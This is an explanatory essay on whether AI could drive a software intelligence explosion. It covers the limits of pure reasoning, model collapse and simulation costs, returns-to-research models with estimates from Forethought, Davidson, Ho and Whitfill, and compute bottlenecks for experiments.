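Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008) criticises the belief that greater intelligence could solve problems such as ageing by thought alone. Kelly argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the body functions just by reading the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because this also requires experiments on cells, animals and people, which take time. Timothy Lee makes a similar objection to simulation in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI). He argues that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world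 data, and that people have drawn the wrong lesson from the success of computer chess.

Kelly may underestimate how much existing research leaves undiscovered. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described abnormal blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. Almost nobody had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments, and a small clinical trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every published paper might find many such connections, but Swanson's idea still had to be tested on patients.

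Kelly's objection is also stronger against superhuman science than against general intelligence, because people can't discover how a new drug behaves without testing it either. A generally intelligent system must be able to plan the test and understand the results, which it could learn to do from records of earlier tests.

### What follows from known rules and what somebody must observe

The amount that reasoning can add varies from one question to another:

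| Question | What follows from known rules | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best move in this chess position? | The complete answer, given enough computation | Nothing |
| Where will a thrown ball land? | The shape of its path | Its speed and direction, and the wind |
| Is a new drug safe? | Part of its chemistry | Its effects on many different patients |
| What does this customer want? | Very little | The customer's answers and choices |

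Even physics relies on facts that nobody can deduce. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, contains at least 19 constants that physicists must measure because the theory does not determine them. A system that began with pure mathematics would have no way to know their values.

The data processing inequality states this limit formally. Let *W* be some unknown feature of the world, *X* the data that a system has about it, and *Y* anything the system computes from *X* without looking again. Then

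*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that another removes. For example, a computer with a record of a thousand fair coin tosses can analyse them forever without learning how the next toss will land. The same applies to text that a model writes for its own training.

Finzi and colleagues argue that the inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything that follows from the rules. For a real computer, the results of a long calculation are new, so AlphaZero could learn by playing itself even though its games contained no information that was not already in the rules and the learning program. Similarly, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but anyone who needs them still has to calculate them. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity, their measure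 of learnable structure, to count gains like these.

One of their experiments separates the two kinds of ignorance. They ran a simple rule for four steps on a row of 32 random on-off cells, then hid some of the starting cells. A language model had to predict the final row one cell at a time. With training, it learned to infer the hidden cells from the final cells it had already seen. But with *h* hidden cells, it always started with *h* bits of uncertainty, because it could not learn in advance how those cells were set. The computation it needed also grew exponentially with *h*, apparently because it had to consider all 2^*h* possibilities. The model could deduce the consequences of the rule, but it could not determine the hidden cells without seeing them or evidence of them.

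What a system learns also depends on how its data is arranged. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other put the final position first. The second format was harder to learn, but models trained on it were better at judging who was ahead. Rearranging data requires no new observation, so an AI could make improvements like this without outside help. However, learning more structure from data does not guarantee better results on every task, because the structure may be irrelevant to the task.

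### When a system learns from its own output

A system can also lose information when it trains on its own writing. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns only from a thousand documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, and if none does, no later model can recover the fact.

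Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and errors built up. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

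The collapse can be avoided by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple mathematical case, replacing the data every time multiplied the error by the number of generations. Keeping all the data limited the increase to a factor of about 1.64, however many generations followed. Checking also helps, since a system that keeps only proofs that pass a computer check can train on its own work without adding false ones. But no such check exists for an invented measurement, which may be consistent with every known law and still be wrong.

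### What an exact simulation would cost

A system that already knew the laws of physics and the state of its surroundings might try to calculate everything else. At the smallest scale, this quickly becomes impossible for ordinary computers. Take particles that can each be in one of two states. Fifty of them have 2^50 possible combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^15. Quantum theory requires a separate number for each combination, because the particles can be in a mixture of all of them at once. At 16 bytes per number, the list takes up

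2^50 × 16 bytes ≈ 1.8 × 10^16 bytes, or about 18 petabytes.

Every added particle doubles the total. If the company with 100,000 chips had 80 gigabytes of memory on each, its 8 petabytes would be enough for 48 particles, which need 4.5 petabytes, but not 49. Buying another 100,000 chips would let it add one particle. For 300 particles, the list would contain about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

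A program can save memory by recalculating numbers instead of storing them, but then the running time grows exponentially. Better methods exist for special cases, such as particles that interact only weakly, but no known method efficiently simulates every quantum system on an ordinary computer. This is a much harder obstacle than inefficient code, because even cutting memory use by a factor of a million would let the program simulate only about 20 more particles.

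Chaos causes trouble at larger scales. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially:

error after time *t* ≈ *ε* e^(*λt*)

where *ε* is the initial error and *λ* is its rate of growth. Suppose that errors double every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only about ten days. More computation can't make up for an inaccurate measurement, so even a perfect weather model would need a constant supply of new observations.

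### When an approximate simulation is enough

Most useful simulations leave out nearly all the details of what they simulate. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking its atoms, because the result depends on averages such as the strength of steel. A chaotic system may also have predictable averages. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who can't forecast such a system's exact state may still learn how often it will be in each kind of state. For the same reason, scientists can describe a region's climate without predicting its weather on a particular day next year.

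A system can also learn shortcuts. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules, some patterns of cells travel across the grid. A computer too slow to update every cell could learn to recognise these patterns and predict what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a simpler system of this kind and found that those with too little computing power to run every step learned such patterns instead.

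Chemists use a similar shortcut called density functional theory. It replaces the enormous list of numbers that describes the electrons' quantum state with the density of electrons at each point in space, so the computation typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons instead of exponentially. Doubling the number of electrons takes about eight times as much computation. The method would be exact if anyone knew the correct formula for one part of the energy. Chemists use approximations instead, many of them fitted to experimental results, and an approximation that works for one kind of material can fail for another.

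An AI therefore has to know where its approximation stops working. This is especially difficult when it searches for the best plan in simulation, because the search can favour plans that exploit the simulation's mistakes, as happened with Ha and Schmidhuber's agent. Checking a few plans against reality can expose such mistakes with much less work than testing every plan.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows how far a limited set of observations can go. Its 2020 version learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured, and DeepMind later used it to predict more than 200 million others. This took far less computation than simulating the movement of every atom, but it depended on the measurements, which biologists had spent about fifty years collecting.

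## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

AI research depends less than most science on slow observation of the outside world, so an AI that can do this research could keep improving the software it runs on. The same chips could then run more or better AI researchers, which might find the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress on fixed hardware speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

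### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". Their later book collects the posts and a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky expected fast progress because an AI, unlike people, could redesign the mind that does the research. Hanson thought most progress came from many small innovations, made by many people who copy and trade with one another. He therefore doubted that one AI project could improve fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind.

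In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restates the dispute as a question about returns on investment. If a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, how large is the gain, and can the system reinvest it? He looks for evidence in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. For example, the brains of human ancestors kept growing even though larger brains use more energy. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because evolution was also improving the brain's wiring. He does not treat it as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

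Yudkowsky left the main question open. He proposed that each side express the returns it expected as a curve, so that people could test the curves against historical evidence.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers now usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*φ* × *L*^*λ*

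where *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent *φ* shows how past progress affects further progress. If *φ* is 1, the same number of researchers can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If it is lower, they achieve a smaller percentage each year because good ideas get harder to find. The exponent *λ* shows how much it helps to have more researchers at once. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of their work overlaps or they get in each other's way.

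Together, the exponents give the returns to research effort:

*r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*)

If research labour doubles every year and software improves at a steady rate, software efficiency doubles *r* times a year. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research labour.

As long as people do the research, *L* depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* depends on *A*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *kA*, where *k* is another constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

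(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *ck*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − (1 − *φ*))

The growth rate rises with *A* only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *φ*, which means that *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(*λ*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. Suppose that *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
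|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7.2 years | 27 years |

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling in the model takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the total time never exceeds about 29 months, however many doublings follow.

At *r* = 0.7, progress keeps slowing down but never stops. A software intelligence explosion requires *r* to stay above 1 for some time, but the hypothesis sets no deadline, so a system with a lower *r* could still reach general intelligence if it needed only a few more doublings. Little changes suddenly at *r* = 1. With the same starting assumptions, a 1,000-fold gain takes 3.8 years if *r* is 1.1 and 7.2 years if it is 0.9.

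But the model begins with AI that already does all the research, so it can't show how anyone would build such a system.

### Why the fast case must end

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinite progress. The model stops matching reality once software nears the best possible for the chips. Forethought's lower estimate of the room for improvement was six orders of magnitude, or about 20 doublings. At *r* = 1.5, those doublings would take just under 29 months in total, and the last would take about two days.

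A real system might not be able to improve that fast even if room remained. In each round, the AI has to find an improvement, build the new system and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but it happens in steps. If every step takes at least an hour, only a finite number fit into a year, and each one adds a finite amount.

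Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time requires capability to rise without limit over the generations and the generation times to add up to a finite total. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the times have a finite total. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year and so on, infinitely many doublings take four years. But if the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and the system never reaches infinite capability in finite time, however large each improvement is. Liu and colleagues also note that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

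Large training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. More efficient training would shorten them, and a company can also keep improving a model it has already trained. Some changes take only seconds, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, but Ord expects that changing only this program would soon stop helping.

Ord describes a plausible path in which automation first shortens each round of improvement, so growth speeds up. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady rate, then levels off as software approaches its limits. Progress could still be extremely rapid by present standards.

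How much the growth would matter for general intelligence depends on what *A* measures. A system's average time between mistakes on a fixed set of office tasks could rise to infinity, but this would mean only that the system had become perfect at those tasks. Ord similarly argues that even if efficiency gains made effective compute unlimited, present methods might not produce a system that does well in fields where no program can grade the answers. A value of *r* above 1 would therefore be evidence of fast progress in whatever the researchers had measured, not necessarily in everything people can do.

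### Estimates from the historical record

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how long efficiency had taken to double in several fields:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 16 months |
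| Running image-recognition systems | 15 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training language models | 8 months |
| Running language models, measured by cost | 3.6 months |

The figure for training language models leaves out improvements made after pretraining, while the figure for running them includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson therefore settled on a doubling time of about six months for both. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in each field and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. For example, if effort had doubled every nine months, a six-month doubling time for software would give an *r* of 1.5.

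Most other kinds of software have not improved this steadily. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms of all kinds, which found that close to half of the types had barely become more efficient on very large data sets over several decades. An AI built on very different principles might therefore not continue the recent trend.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a measure of research effort. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 percent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields include values below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

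Counting papers misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for instance, uses a technique called residual connections, which owes much to research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Research effort is then a weighted average of growth in computation and staff. With continuous annual growth rates of 1.3 for computation, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software, and a weight of about two-thirds on computation, the result is

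*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, and it leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise *r*. They also calculate that a fixed supply of chips for experiments could cut all their estimates by a factor of three, to below 1.

Chan and colleagues used the averages from the three fields, *λ* = 1.40 and 1 − *φ* = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate:

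1. Each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long.
2. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency.
4. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

AI would then make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year. Chan and colleagues offer this as an illustration, assuming that *r* stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

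The result also depends on *λ*, which the data determine poorly. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of their work would probably overlap. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that errors in the two exponents partly cancel when they calculate *r*. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 0.7, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

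Chan and colleagues list reasons past estimates could be too high or too low. The estimates may overstate software's contribution, because computation was growing at the same time and some innovations work better at larger scales. But most estimates leave out advances in post-training and in the tools that models use. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

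### Forethought's forecast

Forethought used a similar model to forecast how much progress AI would make after it took over all AI research. The forecast begins with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much research labour, while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times, because the systems would duplicate some work and would have to share the same chips. In a survey of five researchers, the estimated speed-ups in overall AI progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Forethought assumed that software progress would initially become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It gave *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and reduced it as software approached its limits. It then ran the model many times with values drawn from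 these ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the original ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to growth in computation. With fixed chips, software would have to supply that half too, so three years of overall progress would require six years of software progress. An average sixfold speed-up would fit that into one year. The median initial speed-up is already eightfold, so the 60 percent figure depends more on the first jump in research labour than on improvements that speed up later ones.

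The acceleration may be brief. Forethought assumes that *r* falls by an equal amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and software has ten orders of magnitude of room, or about 33 doublings, *r* falls below 1 after five or six doublings. Software is then only about 45 times as efficient as at the start, and each later doubling takes longer than the last. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require an average speed-up of 20. Forethought thinks this is plausible only if the limits are more than ten orders of magnitude away and *r* stays high until software nears them.

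### Whether the present loop is strong enough

Estimates of *r* describe what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their data, raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. They estimate the returns to research at about 1, so the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point also makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

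When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is too high, but they expect the gain per point to increase as AI takes over more research.

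In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam uses their model and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Naam argues that AI research has sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources. On this view, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

If the gain were 9 percent per point instead of 15, the loop would be too weak by a factor of less than 2. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey in which technical workers said AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of between 2 and 4.5 percent per point, which would make the loop too weak by a factor of about 3.5 to 7. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable if the true gain is close to what these workers reported, though most of them do not work at leading AI companies, where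 the gains may be larger.

The need for exponentially more resources is weaker evidence against an explosion, because research labour would also grow exponentially if AI supplied it. At *r* = 1, for example, software keeps improving at a steady rate only because the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that new data could change the conclusion. He argues mainly against a sudden explosion, and he still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, which is compatible with the hypothesis.

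### Losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He argues that explosive progress requires AI to keep building better models, each improvement to lead to a larger one, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that adding agents and computation will produce more repetition.

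Lambert's main example is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, often to gain the last few percentage points on one task without making the model worse at others. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that intelligence gets harder to understand as science learns more about it.

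The model already includes part of this friction, because human researchers also duplicate one another's work and run out of easy ideas, which lowers *λ* and *φ*. Lambert's argument would reduce the estimates of *r* only if AI researchers lost more efficiency than people do. They might, since thousands of copies of one AI could all try the same idea. A company could reduce this duplication by giving the copies different instructions and a shared record of results.

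Judging many goals at once is a more serious difficulty for the hypothesis, because general intelligence requires improvement across many tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also think progress is more likely to accelerate first in skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could keep getting better at optimising its own training code without improving at work where success is harder to define.

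Lambert's earlier prediction, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, has held up less well. Lambert expected AI to become more reliable at many tasks rather than superhuman at a few, and not to transform whole fields. In 2026 AI proved famous conjectures, which is strong evidence against this prediction in mathematics.

Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic about the feedback loop. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, he estimates that each year algorithms have improved three- to fourfold, while research staff have doubled and hardware has grown fourfold. If the extra staff accounted for all the progress, a 3.5-fold yearly improvement would imply an *r* of about 1.8. If they accounted for only half of it, *r* would be about 0.9. Greenblatt's uncertainty is therefore largely about how much of the progress came from labour and how much from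 computation.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

AI might speed up most of a research project but leave people to do the rest. If people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the project cannot go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If their share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times the usual speed. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the tasks that remain.

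The same problem can occur inside the software. Suppose half the computation in a training run goes to a step AI can improve and half to a step it can't. Reducing the first half to nothing would only double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck. Some improvements, such as keeping the chips busy more of the time, also have natural limits.

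Chan and colleagues reply that fast enough automation could overcome these bottlenecks in principle, citing a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors. That model includes improvements in hardware as well as software, so it provides weaker support for an explosion on fixed chips. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow everything else.

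### Whether the numbers are too precise

Forethought warns that its forecast is subject to "garbage in, garbage out". For example, in its model, progress has a roughly 60 percent chance of accelerating after the initial speed-up. This follows almost directly from the assumed range for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6, since about 58 percent of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale Forethought uses. Lowering both ends of the range by a quarter would reduce the chance to about 45 percent.

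The equation may also be wrong. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automation could quickly multiply research labour many times over. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it would predict any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that historical growth rates may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if research effort grew extremely quickly. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation that limits the benefit of adding researchers until software improves, but it is harder to fit to data.

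The models are still useful for identifying which assumptions matter. Without them, it would be hard to see how heavily Forethought's forecast depends on the initial speed-up, or that the returns to research affect how long the hypothesis would take to come true more than whether it could.

A reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested studying the obstacles to automating research directly, such as how much data an AI needs to learn a new task. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate the causes of software progress. Researchers could train models with old and new data to measure how much of the gain comes from data, as Patel and Han have since done on a small scale. They could also randomly assign research teams different amounts of computation and compare how many useful algorithms each finds.

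## Whether progress stalls without more chips for experiments

AI researchers seldom know in advance which ideas will work. They find out by training models, which takes computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development computation in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public model. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore add millions of automated researchers and progress only a little faster, because the researchers would all be waiting for the same chips.

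The need for more chips to run experiments is probably the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, who thinks such an explosion is possible, agrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can plan their experiments more carefully, but only up to a point. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. If the number of experiments cannot grow, progress slows.

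### How well thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *α* is the weight on computation. All three quantities start at 1, their present level. The parameter *ρ* shows how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

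If *ρ* is above 0, labour and computation are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If *ρ* is below 0, they are complements, like taxis and drivers. Once every taxi has a driver, hiring more drivers achieves little. If *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), so more labour always helps, but by less and less.

Suppose that the two inputs have equal weight, experiment compute stays at 1 and research labour rises a thousandfold. At *ρ* = −0.2, the pace of progress is

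*Y* = [0.5 + 0.5 × 1000^(−0.2)]^(−5) ≈ 10

With unlimited labour, the second term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present one. Other values of *ρ* give:

| *ρ* | Elasticity *σ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
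| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5 times | about 6 times |

Epoch AI used the formula to argue against an explosion, in a post that Davidson quotes. Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that at this value an acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson could not work out where the figure of ten came from, but he agrees that with this *ρ* progress could never be more than about six times as fast as now.

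Capability can keep growing even if the pace of progress is capped. Suppose that software efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research, and that the pace immediately jumps to six times its old level and can go no higher. Suppose also that *φ*, the effect of past progress on further progress, is 0, close to the average that Chan and colleagues used. Efficiency then grows by the same amount every year, about eight times its starting level. Software would be about 9 times as efficient after one year and 84 times after ten, but the tenth doubling alone would take some 60 years. Such a slowdown would rule out an explosion, but it would not rule out reaching general intelligence without more hardware.

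### Whether manufacturing is a good guide to AI research

Economists' estimates of *ρ* run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher *ρ* in AI research. The estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies of longer periods also find values nearer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new balance of inputs. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could do this in days or weeks.

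To show that labour could in principle replace computation altogether, he imagines so many AIs that they could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because the AIs run on chips too, and reasoning through a multiplication takes far more computation than performing it directly.

A better argument is that the economic studies count workers but ignore how able they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but there is a good reason to think ability affects progress differently from headcount. A thousand more equally able researchers would propose more experiments than the chips can run, while a better researcher would choose more informative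 ones, which has the same effect as adding chips. At *ρ* = −0.4, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress only 5 times as fast. If those researchers also made each experiment ten times as useful, progress would be about 39 times as fast, and the ceiling would rise from 6 times to 57 times.

Davidson also argues that a company needs only one way to improve AI without large experiments. It might improve the programs that give a model its tools, have models produce training data for their successors, or design better tests. The formula assumes that the weakest part of the research process limits the whole, but he thinks AI companies could switch to whichever method makes the best use of abundant thinking. His argument works only if at least one of these methods can improve AI enough. Keeping the chips busier, for example, soon reaches its limit, and producing data with models also takes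 computation.

Davidson's last argument is that the ceilings are too low to be believable. He finds it implausible that progress would speed up less than tenfold if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today, and somewhat implausible that it would speed up less than thirtyfold. He concludes that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0. He based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

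Within Davidson's range, the exact value of *ρ* matters little at first. With ten times the labour, progress is 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 times as fast at *ρ* = −0.2 and more than 300 times as fast at *ρ* = 0. He therefore expects a shortage of computation to hold back the later stages of an explosion, after software has already improved by a few factors of ten.

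### Whether experiments have to be large

Davidson thinks the number of experiments limits research, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. The company imagined earlier can complete about a hundred experiments of 10^24 FLOP on a quarter of its chips while it trains its next model. If its software became ten times as efficient, it could train equally capable test models with 10^23 FLOP each and complete about a thousand experiments. Both inputs to research would then grow without new chips.

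The sceptic answers that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. The company's next model will still use 10^26 FLOP, however good the software is. If the company has to test ideas at one-hundredth of that size before it can trust them, each test still takes 10^24 FLOP, and the company can still run only a hundred. It could also use its automated researchers' chips for experiments, but these are half of its total, so this would at most triple the number of tests.

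Davidson replies that researchers may learn to predict large runs from tests that use a smaller and smaller share of the company's computation. He adds that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run had fallen. If those experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

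However, history rules out only a very severe bottleneck, because research labour was growing at the same time. If it had grown a hundredfold while the number of near-frontier experiments stayed level, research would still have become about four times as productive under the formula with *ρ* = −0.4. That might have been enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Steady progress in the past is therefore compatible with a ceiling not far above the present pace.

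Small experiments may not show which ideas will work at large scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, so a researcher with only small models might have dropped the method.

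A University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest ones had needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm. A commenter on the LessWrong version called this false, saying that the three largest advances the team identified were first developed at a tiny scale. The commenter granted that the versions in modern models probably came from larger experiments, but doubted that this later work had added much.

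The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the commenter. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was already clear and growing in their runs of about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The company could do three billion such runs with the compute for one full training run. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. A researcher choosing among a thousand new ideas would have to find the few whose advantage lasts, and Paino's remark suggests that many ideas lose theirs.

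A company could also avoid the problem for a while by making its models cheaper instead of more capable. If it held capability constant, its final training runs would shrink as software improved, and so would the experiments needed to prepare for them. It could then run more copies of an equally capable model and use them to develop a more capable one, though that would still require large experiments.

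Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the bottleneck. He defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware, which would require software efficiency to double about every three weeks. His estimate is for progress at that speed, not for whether AI could ever reach general intelligence on fixed chips. Ho, who expects the bottleneck to be strong, gives about a 15 percent chance of the same amount of progress in a year, so their estimates differ less than their arguments suggest.

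### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly records in all. Computation became much cheaper over this period compared with researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with computation, it should respond by buying far more computation for each researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated *σ* from the equation

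ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *K* is research computation, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computation.

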